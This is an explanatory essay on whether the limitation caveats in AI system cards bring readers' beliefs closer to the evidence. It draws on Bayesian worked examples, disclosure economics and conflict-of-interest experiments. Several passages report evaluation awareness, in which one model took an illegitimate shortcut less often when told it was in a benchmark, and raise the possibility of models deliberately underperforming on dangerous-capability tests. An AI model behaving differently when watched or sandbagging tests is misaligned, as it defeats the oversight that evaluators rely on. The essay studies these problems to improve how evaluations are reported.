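# Whether disclosing evaluation limitations helps or misleads readers of AI safety reports

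## What AI safety reports admit, and what it would mean for that to help

An AI safety report is a published account of how an AI model was tested for danger, written by the model's developer or an outside evaluator. The best-known kind is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report test results, describe the model's safeguards and explain the decision to release it. System cards are long, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a single model, runs to more than 200 pages.

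Most of those pages describe evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. An evaluation might be a set of virology questions or a simulated office in which the model could delete files without asking. Developers publish caveats with the results, or statements that a result is limited, uncertain or open to another reading. The question of whether those caveats bring readers' beliefs closer to what the evidence supports is more about readers than about AI, and much of the evidence on it comes from medicine, finance and science communication.

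### Who writes the reports and who relies on them

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of the two Claude models in-house. Outside groups also run tests, which are usually described in the developer's own report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models, and by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk.

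*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives two reasons for publishing evaluation results. They build public trust by providing evidence for safety claims, and they let third parties scrutinise the methods. These aims can conflict, since a frank caveat helps third parties judge the methods but may reduce public trust. Developers have also committed to publishing. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, critics said it had broken promises made to the US government and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic now has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

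Officials and journalists read the cards, and so do campaigners. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers by what their cards disclose about testing, citing specific pages. Other researchers look for weak arguments. The post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that OpenAI published strong biology scores for its o3 model without explaining how it got from the scores to its conclusion about risk. A business customer about to let GPT-6 Astra work on company systems would want to know that OpenAI's monitor may miss misbehaviour, or catch it only after the harm. The wider public presumably learns most of this second-hand, from a news story or a summary.

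### One negative result and its caveats

Developers judge test results against danger thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) calls its threshold a "Critical Capability Level" and defines it as a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes countermeasures. OpenAI has two such levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

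OpenAI ran four tests for the Critical level on GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the best score it reported on each.

| What the model had to predict | Best score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package (used in gene delivery) | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How single changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
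| Which mutations arise as a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra reached none of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. A negative result in a safety report is typically a finding like this one, that the model did not reach the danger threshold. Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and novel biological weapons, and three weeks later its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported another negative result.

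Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats evaluations as laboratory experiments and asks what each one measured and which claims that measurement supports. A valid result can still fail to support a broader claim. OpenAI measured how well Astra predicted the outcomes of certain experiments, but the claim is about weapons. Several kinds of caveat apply to the gap between that measurement and the claim.

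The most visible limitation is that the tasks are unrealistic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer for policymakers that safety evaluations measure proxies for the risk, since nobody makes a bioweapon as a test. The protein in OpenAI's second test is not itself a biological threat, and the virus in the fourth infects only bacteria. OpenAI argues that the protein task is easier than open-ended design, so a model that does badly on it probably lacks the more dangerous skill. That is reasonable, but it depends on what score counts as doing badly. For three of the four tests, OpenAI writes that setting a threshold was difficult and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline in one case. A threshold of 0.35 instead of 0.60 on the protein test would have reversed the result.

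Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's ability (it can do at least this) but never an upper bound. Safety training can also hide what a model knows, because a refusal to answer looks like a wrong answer. On one of OpenAI's tests for the lower biological threshold, where the threshold was 80%, Astra scored 63% on its answers as given and 90% with every refusal counted as a success.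 For three of the four Critical tests, OpenAI therefore also reported scores from a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse.

Small samples also limit many results. When Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone plan a chemical attack, two compared its help to that of a knowledgeable expert and another gave it zero. Testing time can be short too. Apollo Research had three days with Astra. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, lists statistical uncertainty, elicitation and proper baselines among the things an evaluator must get right for a finding to be valid.

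Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that a model may state this recognition in its written reasoning or show it only in its internal workings, where testers need special tools to find it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a quick, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. In a test of dangerous skills, a model that recognises the test might do badly on purpose, which would make a reassuring score worthless.

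Finally, the developer evaluates its own model. OpenAI, which sells the model, also chose the four biology tests, set the thresholds, ran the model on the tests and drew the conclusion.

These caveats bias results in different directions. Refusals make a model look less capable than it is. Contamination, where the model has already seen the test material in training, makes it look more capable, and OpenAI warns that Astra's perfect score on one hacking benchmark may be partly due to it. For evaluation awareness, the direction may be unknown. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its report on the later Claude Mythos 5.2 but, cheema complains, gives little or no estimate of how far or in which direction it shifts the results, so a reader who takes the caveat seriously still does not know how to adjust for it.

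### Caveats about the source and caveats about the evidence

An AI safety report can contain two kinds of admission. Some concern the source, such as "We ran most of these tests ourselves," which points to a conflict of interest, meaning a personal or commercial stake that gives an adviser reason to slant advice. Others, such as "setting this threshold was difficult," concern the evidence and would hold no matter who ran the test. For example, a bacterial virus is an imperfect stand-in for a human pathogen whether the test is run at OpenAI or in a university laboratory.

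Conflicts of interest and limitations of the evidence also require different judgments from the reader. With a conflict of interest, the reader has to guess how the company's motives affected the report, such as which awkward results it left out and how it decided close calls. The slant likely favors release, since a company wants to release its product, but the reader can't tell how large it is. Readers usually respond by discounting, which means giving a claim less weight because of what they have learned about it or its source. With a limitation of the evidence, the reader has to understand the method well enough to judge how much a survey of 14 experts is worth or how a refusal affects a score, and suspicion of the company can't replace that understanding.

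The best-known experiments on disclosure study conflicts of interest. An adviser reveals a stake in the advice, and the experimenters observe how both sides respond. Most caveats in AI safety reports are about evidence, so anyone who applies a finding about doctors who reveal payments to evaluators who reveal a small sample has to argue that it carries over. Some admissions involve both evidence and interests. When OpenAI calls a threshold hard to set, it is describing the evidence, but it also had to set the threshold and had a stake in the answer.

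### Four things a caveat can change

Studies of disclosure measure several outcomes: whether readers *notice* a caveat, and whether it changes how much they *trust the source*, how much they *believe the claim*, or how they *act*. These studies often use one outcome as a proxy for another.

None of these guarantees the next. A reader who notices that OpenAI surveyed only 14 experts may be impressed by the candour and end up more convinced that Astra is safe than a reader who skipped the sentence. Another may trust Anthropic's honesty completely and still think its panels too small to settle anything. Even the developers' actions don't depend only on what they believe about a model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, yet kept the expanded safeguards it had chosen for the previous model. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution,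 while allowing that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Both decisions are sensible, because the right action depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. An official who thinks a model is probably harmless may have good reason to prepare for the chance that it isn't, so a caveat that leaves the official's plans unchanged hasn't necessarily been ignored.

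Of the four, belief is the one that shows whether a caveat helped. A caveat helps if it improves the reader's calibration, meaning how closely their confidence matches what the evidence supports, and misleads if it worsens it.

For example, suppose the tests, given all their weaknesses, justify 80% confidence that a model is below a danger threshold. A reader who has seen only the headline is 95% confident. The caveats help this reader by lowering that confidence to 85%. A second reader also starts at 95%, but takes the same caveats as proof that the whole exercise is a sham and drops to 40%, so the error grows from 15 points to 40. A third reader distrusts AI companies and starts at 60%. The frankness of the caveats helps this reader by making the company seem more credible, which raises their confidence to 75%.

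A fall in trust can therefore be good or bad. It helped the first reader and hurt the second, and researchers can't distinguish these cases if they record only that "participants trusted the source less." Readers may also start to doubt claims that the caveat doesn't apply to. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra *did* reach its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Its experts had watched the model build working attacks on a current browser and an operating system, and most of the caveats that weaken a negative result don't apply to a demonstrated ability. A reader who distrusts OpenAI in general because of the biology caveats will doubt this finding too, and will be worse informed about the more dangerous capability.

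The 80% is hard to establish in practice, because nobody can look up how much confidence the evidence about a real model warrants, and specialists disagree about it. Researchers can avoid this problem in laboratory experiments by asking people questions with known answers, but those who study real safety reports mostly cannot. They have to settle for narrower checks, such as whether a reader's account of a result keeps the testers' qualification.

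Summaries do drop qualifications, and this can overstate either a model's safety or its danger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short public summary dated September 3, describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, meaning that it keeps more reliably to what its makers and users intend. The matching paragraph of the full system card, which OpenAI revised later that month, also mentions the limitations that evaluation awareness introduces. Leaving them out makes the model look safer than the evidence shows. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 errs in the other direction, stating the company's judgment that the model *has* the capability to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. In the body of the card, Anthropic writes that this is "difficult to say with full confidence" and that it has treated earlier models as having the capability out of caution. Readers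 could easily make a similar mistake with OpenAI's August 2026 announcement that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Shortening this to "has critical cyber capabilities" would report a finding that OpenAI had not yet announced.

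## Theory: how far a caveat should move a reader, and how disclosure can go wrong

Judging whether a caveat moved a reader too far or not far enough requires knowing how far it should have moved them. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the answer for an ideal reader who trusts the report and has the right numbers. But real reports come from developers with a stake in the result, and economists and psychologists have theories about what disclosure does in that case.

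### The ideal reader

Suppose a reader puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 20%. The model then passes a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous, and 20 of those would pass, along with all 800 safe ones. Since only 20 of the 820 models that pass are dangerous, the reader should now put the chance of danger at about 2.4%.

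The reader then comes to a caveat that the testers had little time for elicitation, and takes this to mean that the test catches only 50% of dangerous models. Now 100 dangerous models would pass along with the 800 safe ones, so a model that passes has an 11.1% chance of being dangerous. It is still probably safe, but the risk is more than four times as high as before the caveat. A reader who ignores the caveat would be overconfident, while going back to 20%, as if the test had never been run, would be an overreaction.

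| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 70% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 0% | 20% |

The reader doesn't need to know the catch rate exactly. Someone who thinks 90% and 50% equally likely can use the average, 70%, and get 7.0%. But if a caveat gives no idea of the catch rate, any figure in the right-hand column could be right. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by an international group of researchers, contains a caveat of this kind: "current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability." That may well be true, but it applies equally to a test that catches 20% of dangerous models and one that catches 95%.

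Evaluators can measure a catch rate by running their procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them, and that without this rate nobody can weigh a negative result at all. Even a measured rate will overstate how often the test catches models like the new one if the new model detects the test and underperforms while the control did not.

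The false alarm rate matters too. Suppose the test still catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 85% of safe ones. A pass then leaves a 14.3% chance that the model is dangerous, because safe and dangerous models both rarely pass. Readers therefore need developers to report the false alarm rate as well as how often their testers succeed in drawing out harmful behaviour.

How much this should affect a decision depends on how harmful each mistake would be. By the rule Kaur uses, an official should allow release only if the odds of danger are no greater than the harm of a needless delay divided by the harm of releasing a dangerous model. If a dangerous release would be 20 times as harmful as a needless delay, the official can accept a risk of up to about 4.8%, so the caveat that raises the estimated risk from 2.4% to 11.1% should reverse the decision. If it would be 100 times as harmful,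 the limit is about 1%, and the official should refuse release with or without the caveat.

### How much a clean record proves

A model may also do something dangerous only occasionally, and a short test can miss it by chance. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 3% of the time, it has about a one in 20 chance of failing 100 times in a row. So if a test finds no successes in 100 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three. A 3% rate still matters if someone misusing the model can keep trying, because they would need only about 33 attempts on average to succeed.

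*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold, such as a 1% success rate, runs a number of independent trials and counts the successes. The evaluator can call the capability absent only if a model with a true success rate at or above the threshold would be very unlikely to succeed so few times. "Absent" here means rarer than the threshold, which is weaker than its everyday sense. At the usual 95% confidence, a 1% threshold requires 299 trials if the model never succeeds, or 473 if it succeeds once.

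They add a version that lets evaluators check results as they come in and stop early, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They also correct for testing many capabilities at once. A developer that tests ten dangerous capabilities at 95% confidence has up to a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one, if the tests are independent and the model sits right at the threshold on all ten. The simplest correction makes each test ten times as strict, which raises the number of trials it needs from 299 to 528. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative results were statistically underpowered, with too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

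Negative results are still informative, as Kaur argues. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. That result is about 14 times as likely if the model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly distinguishes those rates. A blanket warning that "benchmarks can't prove safety" would lead readers to underrate the evidence in the first comparison, while "no harmful outputs observed" would lead them to overrate it in the second. Kaur wants developers to report the upper bound on the harm rate, which for 520 clean answers is 0.57% at 95% confidence, or about one in 174.

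Even that figure assumes that the 520 requests are independent, but many benchmarks consist of variations on a few templates. Kaur calculates that with 25 requests per template and a modest correlation between them, a benchmark is only as informative as a set of independent requests about 29% of its size. By that calculation, 520 requests would be equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones. More trials also can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing, such as one that uses a bacterial virus in place of a human pathogen.

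### When the developer has a stake

The discussion so far assumes that the reader takes the report at face value. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) ask what an adviser can credibly tell a decision-maker when their interests differ. In their model, the adviser's messages don't directly affect either side's payoff, and the decision-maker can't check them. Economists call such models "cheap talk". An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives a simple version that fits a developer and a regulator fairly well.

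Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number and the regulator wants to estimate it. The developer would like the estimate to be 0.1 too high, and the regulator knows this. The regulator then can't trust an exact figure. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer of a model at 0.5 would report 0.6. If the regulator subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the developer would report 0.7. Each larger correction would lead to a larger exaggeration, until the figures carried no information.

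The developer can still credibly say "low" or "high", provided the dividing line is at 0.3. The regulator then estimates 0.15, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3, on hearing "low", and 0.65 on hearing "high". A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so has no preference. Below 0.3 the developer does better by saying "low", and above it by saying "high", so neither side has a reason to deviate. A line at 0.5 would fail because the two estimates would be 0.25 and 0.75, and a developer at 0.45, who wants 0.55, would say "high" despite being below the line.

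With a bias of 0.1, at most two messages can work. Each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, and three such ranges don't fit between 0 and 1. A third message is possible only if the bias is below one twelfth. If the bias is a quarter or more, the developer's messages carry no information.

Conflict of interest therefore makes this regulator's estimates less precise, though they are still right on average because the regulator understands the developer's motives. Admitting the conflict doesn't restore the lost detail, since the regulator in this model already knows the exact bias. Bad news is also more precise than good news, because "low" covers less than a third of the scale and "high" covers the rest. That is a reason to take a developer's admission of danger more seriously than its assurance of safety, if the developer wants to look safe. Outsiders may be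 unsure of that, because a company can also gain from seeming to have built something powerful.

### Silence as bad news

Much of a safety report isn't cheap talk, because false claims in it can be exposed. An outside group with access to the model can rerun a benchmark, and a false statement about the number of experts surveyed could come out in court. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most economic theories of direct communication into cheap-talk models like Crawford and Sobel's and models in which people can withhold information but can't lie.

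Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the second kind with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100, the seller knows how many are in it, and any label must be true. A seller who writes "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. A box with no label must be empty. Buyers therefore assume the worst consistent with what the seller has said, so the seller's best policy is to reveal everything. In this process, which economists call unravelling, the sellers with the best boxes label them first, which lowers what buyers expect of the unlabelled ones and gives the sellers with the next best boxes a reason to label theirs. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman facing a buyer, and calls the buyer's attitude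 "extreme skepticism".

By this logic, a developer whose test had caught 90% of dangerous control models would publish the figure. Readers who find no catch rate should therefore assume it was very low and, in the worked example, keep their estimate near 20%. When readers reason this way, a frank developer looks better than a rival that keeps quiet. If they instead take silence at face value, the frank developer looks worse and has less reason to be frank next time.

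The argument needs several assumptions, and safety reports strain most of them:

- **The statements are true and cheap to check.** Outsiders can't rerun a test on a model they have no access to.
- **The reader knows that the developer has the information.** If the developer may never have measured the catch rate, its silence could be innocent, and a developer with a bad figure can hide among those with none. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, cite a theory that sellers sometimes avoid collecting data so that nobody can demand it later.
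- **The reader can tell that something is missing.** Milgrom's buyer can detect any withholding. A journalist may not know that a catch rate is a thing one can measure.
- **Disclosure costs little.** Details of a biological test may be dangerous to publish, and Jin and colleagues mention the fear of lawsuits as another reason for silence.
- **The reader draws the inference.** In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, receivers were too trusting of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

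Long reports raise a further problem. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, so a rational buyer concludes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. Someone reading a developer's two-page summary of a 200-page system card could likewise suspect that the omitted findings are no better than the worst one in the summary.

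### Why disclosure might backfire

In all of these models the reader understands the adviser's motives and adjusts correctly. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, accept that disclosure would probably work if people were perfectly rational, but list reasons why it can go wrong in practice. They write about conflicts of interest, such as when doctors earn money from the treatments they recommend.

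Two of their mechanisms act on the adviser. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers slant their advice further because they expect the audience to discount it. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that this is odd, since an adviser with no scruples would already have slanted the advice as far as possible. It makes more sense for an adviser who wants a limited advantage, like the developer who wants an estimate 0.1 too high. That developer adds 0.1 if the reader is trusting, but adds 0.2 if the reader has been warned and is expected to subtract 0.1. If the reader does subtract 0.1, they end up with the same estimate as they would have without disclosure. If the reader subtracts only 0.05, the estimate ends up 0.15 too high, which is worse than if there had been no warning. So exaggeration does net harm only when the reader's discount is smaller than the extra slant.

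Moral licensing means feeling freer to act badly after feeling that one has done one's duty. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel that the audience has been warned and must now protect itself. Someone writing a safety report might feel the same after finishing the limitations section, and write a more confident conclusion than the test results justify.

The remaining mechanisms affect the person receiving the advice. Anchoring is the tendency to start from a given figure and adjust too little. Someone who reads that a model is 95% likely to be safe, and knows that the source is biased, may lower their estimate to 90% when the evidence supports 80%. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people need to understand how a conflict of interest affects advice to adjust correctly, and that those who don't may ignore the disclosure.

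Insinuation anxiety is a reluctance to reject advice because doing so would suggest that the adviser is corrupt. A patient who turns down a drug trial can normally say they are being cautious. Once the doctor has disclosed being paid for each recruit, refusing looks like an accusation. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a related "panhandler effect", in which people feel pressed to help an adviser who has disclosed an interest. In both cases people may be more likely to follow the advice even though they trust it less.

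Finally, readers may take candour as a sign of reliability, and sometimes they are right to. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that careful developers admit a given weakness 80% of the time and careless ones 40%. An admission should then raise a reader's confidence that the developer is careful from 50% to 67%. But if a law makes every developer include the admission, it no longer helps distinguish the two groups, and confidence should stay at 50%. Readers who still become more confident are misled, even though the admission is true.

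### Predictions in the other direction

Each of the adviser's reactions has a plausible opposite. Loewenstein and colleagues use the term strategic restraint for advisers who tone down their advice because they expect a warned audience to dismiss obviously slanted advice. Writing a disclosure might also remind advisers of their professional duty, rather than make them feel released from it as moral licensing predicts. Advisers who know they must disclose a conflict of interest may also avoid having one. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public disclosure rules on matters such as health and safety do good, it is more often because the disclosing organisations change their behaviour than because the public does. A developer embarrassed to report that it consulted 14 experts might consult 50 next time, which would make the next report more reliable even if nobody had read the caveat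 in the first.

The theories can't settle which of these forces is stronger, but they do predict different observations.

| Prediction | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Strategic exaggeration | Advisers slant more when they think the audience knows of the conflict, even if someone else revealed it |
| Moral licensing | Advisers slant more after disclosing, even when they don't expect the audience to discount the advice |
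| Too little adjustment | People's estimates stay close to the adviser's figure after they learn of the bias, and move when that figure moves |
| Insinuation anxiety | People trust advice less after a disclosure but follow it more, and the effect shrinks when they decide in private |
| Candour read as reliability | People believe a source's other claims more after it admits a weakness |
| Strategic restraint | Advisers slant less when they think the audience knows of the conflict |
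| Reminder of duty | Advisers slant less after writing a disclosure, even one that they think nobody will read |
| Avoidance of conflicts | Advisers turn down payments that they would have to reveal |

Exaggeration and licensing are easy to confuse because in most real cases the adviser both discloses the conflict and expects the audience to react. An experiment has to separate the two, for instance by having a third party reveal the conflict.

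The mechanisms also differ in how well they fit AI safety reports. Insinuation anxiety should be weak among people reading a PDF, because they don't have to refuse anyone in person. It could matter more for an outside evaluator who depends on the developer for access to the next model. It should hardly apply to caveats about evidence, because saying that three days is a short time for testing doesn't imply that the company is corrupt. Anchoring can occur without any conflict of interest. A reader who sees a headline conclusion on page 2 and the reasons to doubt it on page 140 could adjust too little.

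## Laboratory experiments on people who disclose a conflict

Some theories predict that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest will slant their advice more, and others predict that they will slant it less. Researchers have tested this by paying volunteers to advise each other, and have found both results. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether the advisers could have refused the conflict and whether anyone could catch them exaggerating.

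### The coin-jar experiment

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known of these experiments in 2005. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes it in full. The researchers asked 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to value six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. Some students acted as advisers, who examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The rest acted as estimators. For each jar, they read one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and then made their own estimate. The experimenters shuffled the suggestions in every round so that no adviser could build a reputation with a particular estimator.

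Estimators earned $5 for coming within 50 cents of the true value, less for a larger error, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale for their estimators' accuracy, and the estimators knew this. A second group had a conflict of interest that the estimators didn't know about. These advisers earned more the further the estimate exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. A third group had the same conflict, but a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator that the adviser was "paid based on how high the estimator is" in valuing the jar. Every adviser also recorded a private best guess and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the experimenters could measure what advisers believed.

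| Average per jar | Aligned pay | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

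Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested values $3.32 above their private guesses. Disclosure more than doubled that, to $7.10. Estimators became more suspicious and discounted the suggestions by about $2.50 more, but this didn't make up for the $4 rise in the suggestions themselves. With disclosure, estimators made larger errors and earned about a fifth less, while their advisers earned more.

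The increases in exaggeration and in error are statistically significant, but both changes in earnings fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level. The rise in the average estimate could easily be due to chance.

The students also tended to undervalue the coins. Even advisers with no reason to mislead guessed $15.62 for jars worth $18.16. Inflated advice therefore pushed estimates towards the truth, and with disclosure the average estimate was only two cents from the average true value. Disclosure still left the typical estimator further from their jar's true value, which can't be seen from the average alone. To check that the undervaluing hadn't produced this result, Cain also measured errors against the average private guess of the advisers with aligned pay. By that measure, disclosure increased the average error from $4.52 to $6.20.

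In the last three rounds, the experimenters announced each jar's true value after the estimates were in. Estimators did no better in those rounds, though three rounds is not much time to learn.

### House prices and the search for a reason

The same researchers then replaced the coins with houses, which people could value more accurately. They showed 261 people the details of four houses near the university that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Only the advisers saw tax valuations and the prices of comparable homes. Each adviser advised the same estimator on all four houses, which gave the adviser some reason to stay believable. Advisers who had to disclose their pay wrote the disclosure by hand.

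Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested prices about $31,000 above their private estimates when the conflict was hidden, and about $52,000 above when it was disclosed. Disclosure made no significant difference to the suggestions of advisers who were paid for accuracy and so had no motive to inflate them. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice by about $14,000 more, but the suggestions were about $19,000 higher. Their average earnings per house fell from $1.37 to $0.87, and this time the loss was statistically significant.

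*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports the house-price study and two experiments on why advisers exaggerate, one of which looked for strategic exaggeration. Loewenstein and colleagues report that many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group strategically toned it down. Suggestions in the house-price study also varied much more with disclosure than without it. Some advisers may therefore become more careful even when average bias increases, so readers can't use the average to predict how a particular developer will respond.

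In the other experiment, people judged it less unethical for an adviser to mislead someone deliberately if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strong evidence for moral licensing, but the experiment measured what people think of misleading advice, and they may excuse it without being more likely to give it.

Moral licensing in general has since lost much of its support. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, including Moore, 2024) repeated a random sample of published licensing experiments online, with samples two and a half times as large. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the repeats. In 20% of the repeats, people who had been prompted to think of themselves as good went on to behave better, the opposite of licensing.

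The experiments in that sample involved acts such as buying green products or recalling a good deed. Their failure to replicate undermines the idea that people who have done something good feel entitled to behave worse later. It has less bearing on the ethics experiment, which was about the simpler idea that an audience can protect itself once warned. So the finding that disclosure makes some advisers exaggerate doesn't depend on moral licensing, but the explanation for it is less certain than it seemed in 2011.

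Sunita Sah directly repeated the house-price experiment in 2019 and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a successful replication. However, Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed the estimators' estimates, made those estimates less accurate or led estimators to discount the advice more. When she pooled her data with the original study's, estimators did end up financially worse off with disclosure. The evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased in this setting is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people who receive the advice.

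### When advisers can refuse the conflict

The advisers in these studies had no say in how the experimenters paid them. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers have a say. They showed advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them exactly how many were filled. Advisees saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they guessed the number of filled dots to within 10.

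In the first experiment, every adviser had a conflict, earning $5 if the advisee guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. The experiment reproduced the coin-jar result. Advice averaged 29 dots too high when the conflict was hidden and 92 too high when advisers had to disclose it. Advisees said they trusted disclosed advice less, so a survey of trust alone would have made disclosure look effective. Yet their guesses were about 100 dots too high after disclosure, compared with 14 when the conflict was hidden.

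In the second experiment, advisers chose between earning $10 if the advisee overestimated the number of dots by at least 100 and earning $5 if the advisee guessed accurately. When nobody would know their choice, 63% took the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and the share of advisees who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Refusing the conflict cost advisers money, since those who accepted it earned $3.33 on average and those who refused earned $1.79. About three-quarters of those who refused gave an ethical reason.

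A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, compared compulsory disclosure with voluntary disclosure.

| | No disclosure | Compulsory | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Advisees who guessed correctly | 30% | 51% | 52% |
| Advisees' average earnings | $1.49 | $2.53 | $2.59 |

Disclosure helped advisees because fewer advisers accepted a conflict of interest. It did not make those who accepted one more honest. Their advice was about 145 dots too high whether or not they had to disclose the conflict.

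Under the voluntary rule, all the advisers who had refused the conflict disclosed their choice, as did 55% of those who had accepted it. But Sah and Loewenstein made sure advisees were told whenever an adviser chose not to disclose. Readers of safety reports get no such notice, so a voluntary rule would probably work less well for them.

An AI developer can't avoid its main conflict of interest, because it will always want to sell its model. But it can reduce what it has to disclose by giving up some of the decisions through which that conflict affects a report, for instance by letting an outside body set its test thresholds.

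### Professional norms and the threat of a fine

*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) argues that disclosing a conflict makes advisers more aware of the norms they believe apply to their role. When ordinary volunteers acted as advisers, disclosure tended to increase bias in financial advice, where they thought self-interest was normal, and to reduce it in medical advice, where they thought the patient came first. Among financial and medical professionals, disclosure typically reduced bias.

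It isn't obvious which norm would come to mind for someone writing a system card. A system card resembles a scientific paper in some respects, and many of its authors are researchers who learned to state the limits of their results, but it also accompanies a product launch. By Sah's argument, writing the same sentence about in-house testing could make one author more careful and another less careful, depending on which norm they have in mind.

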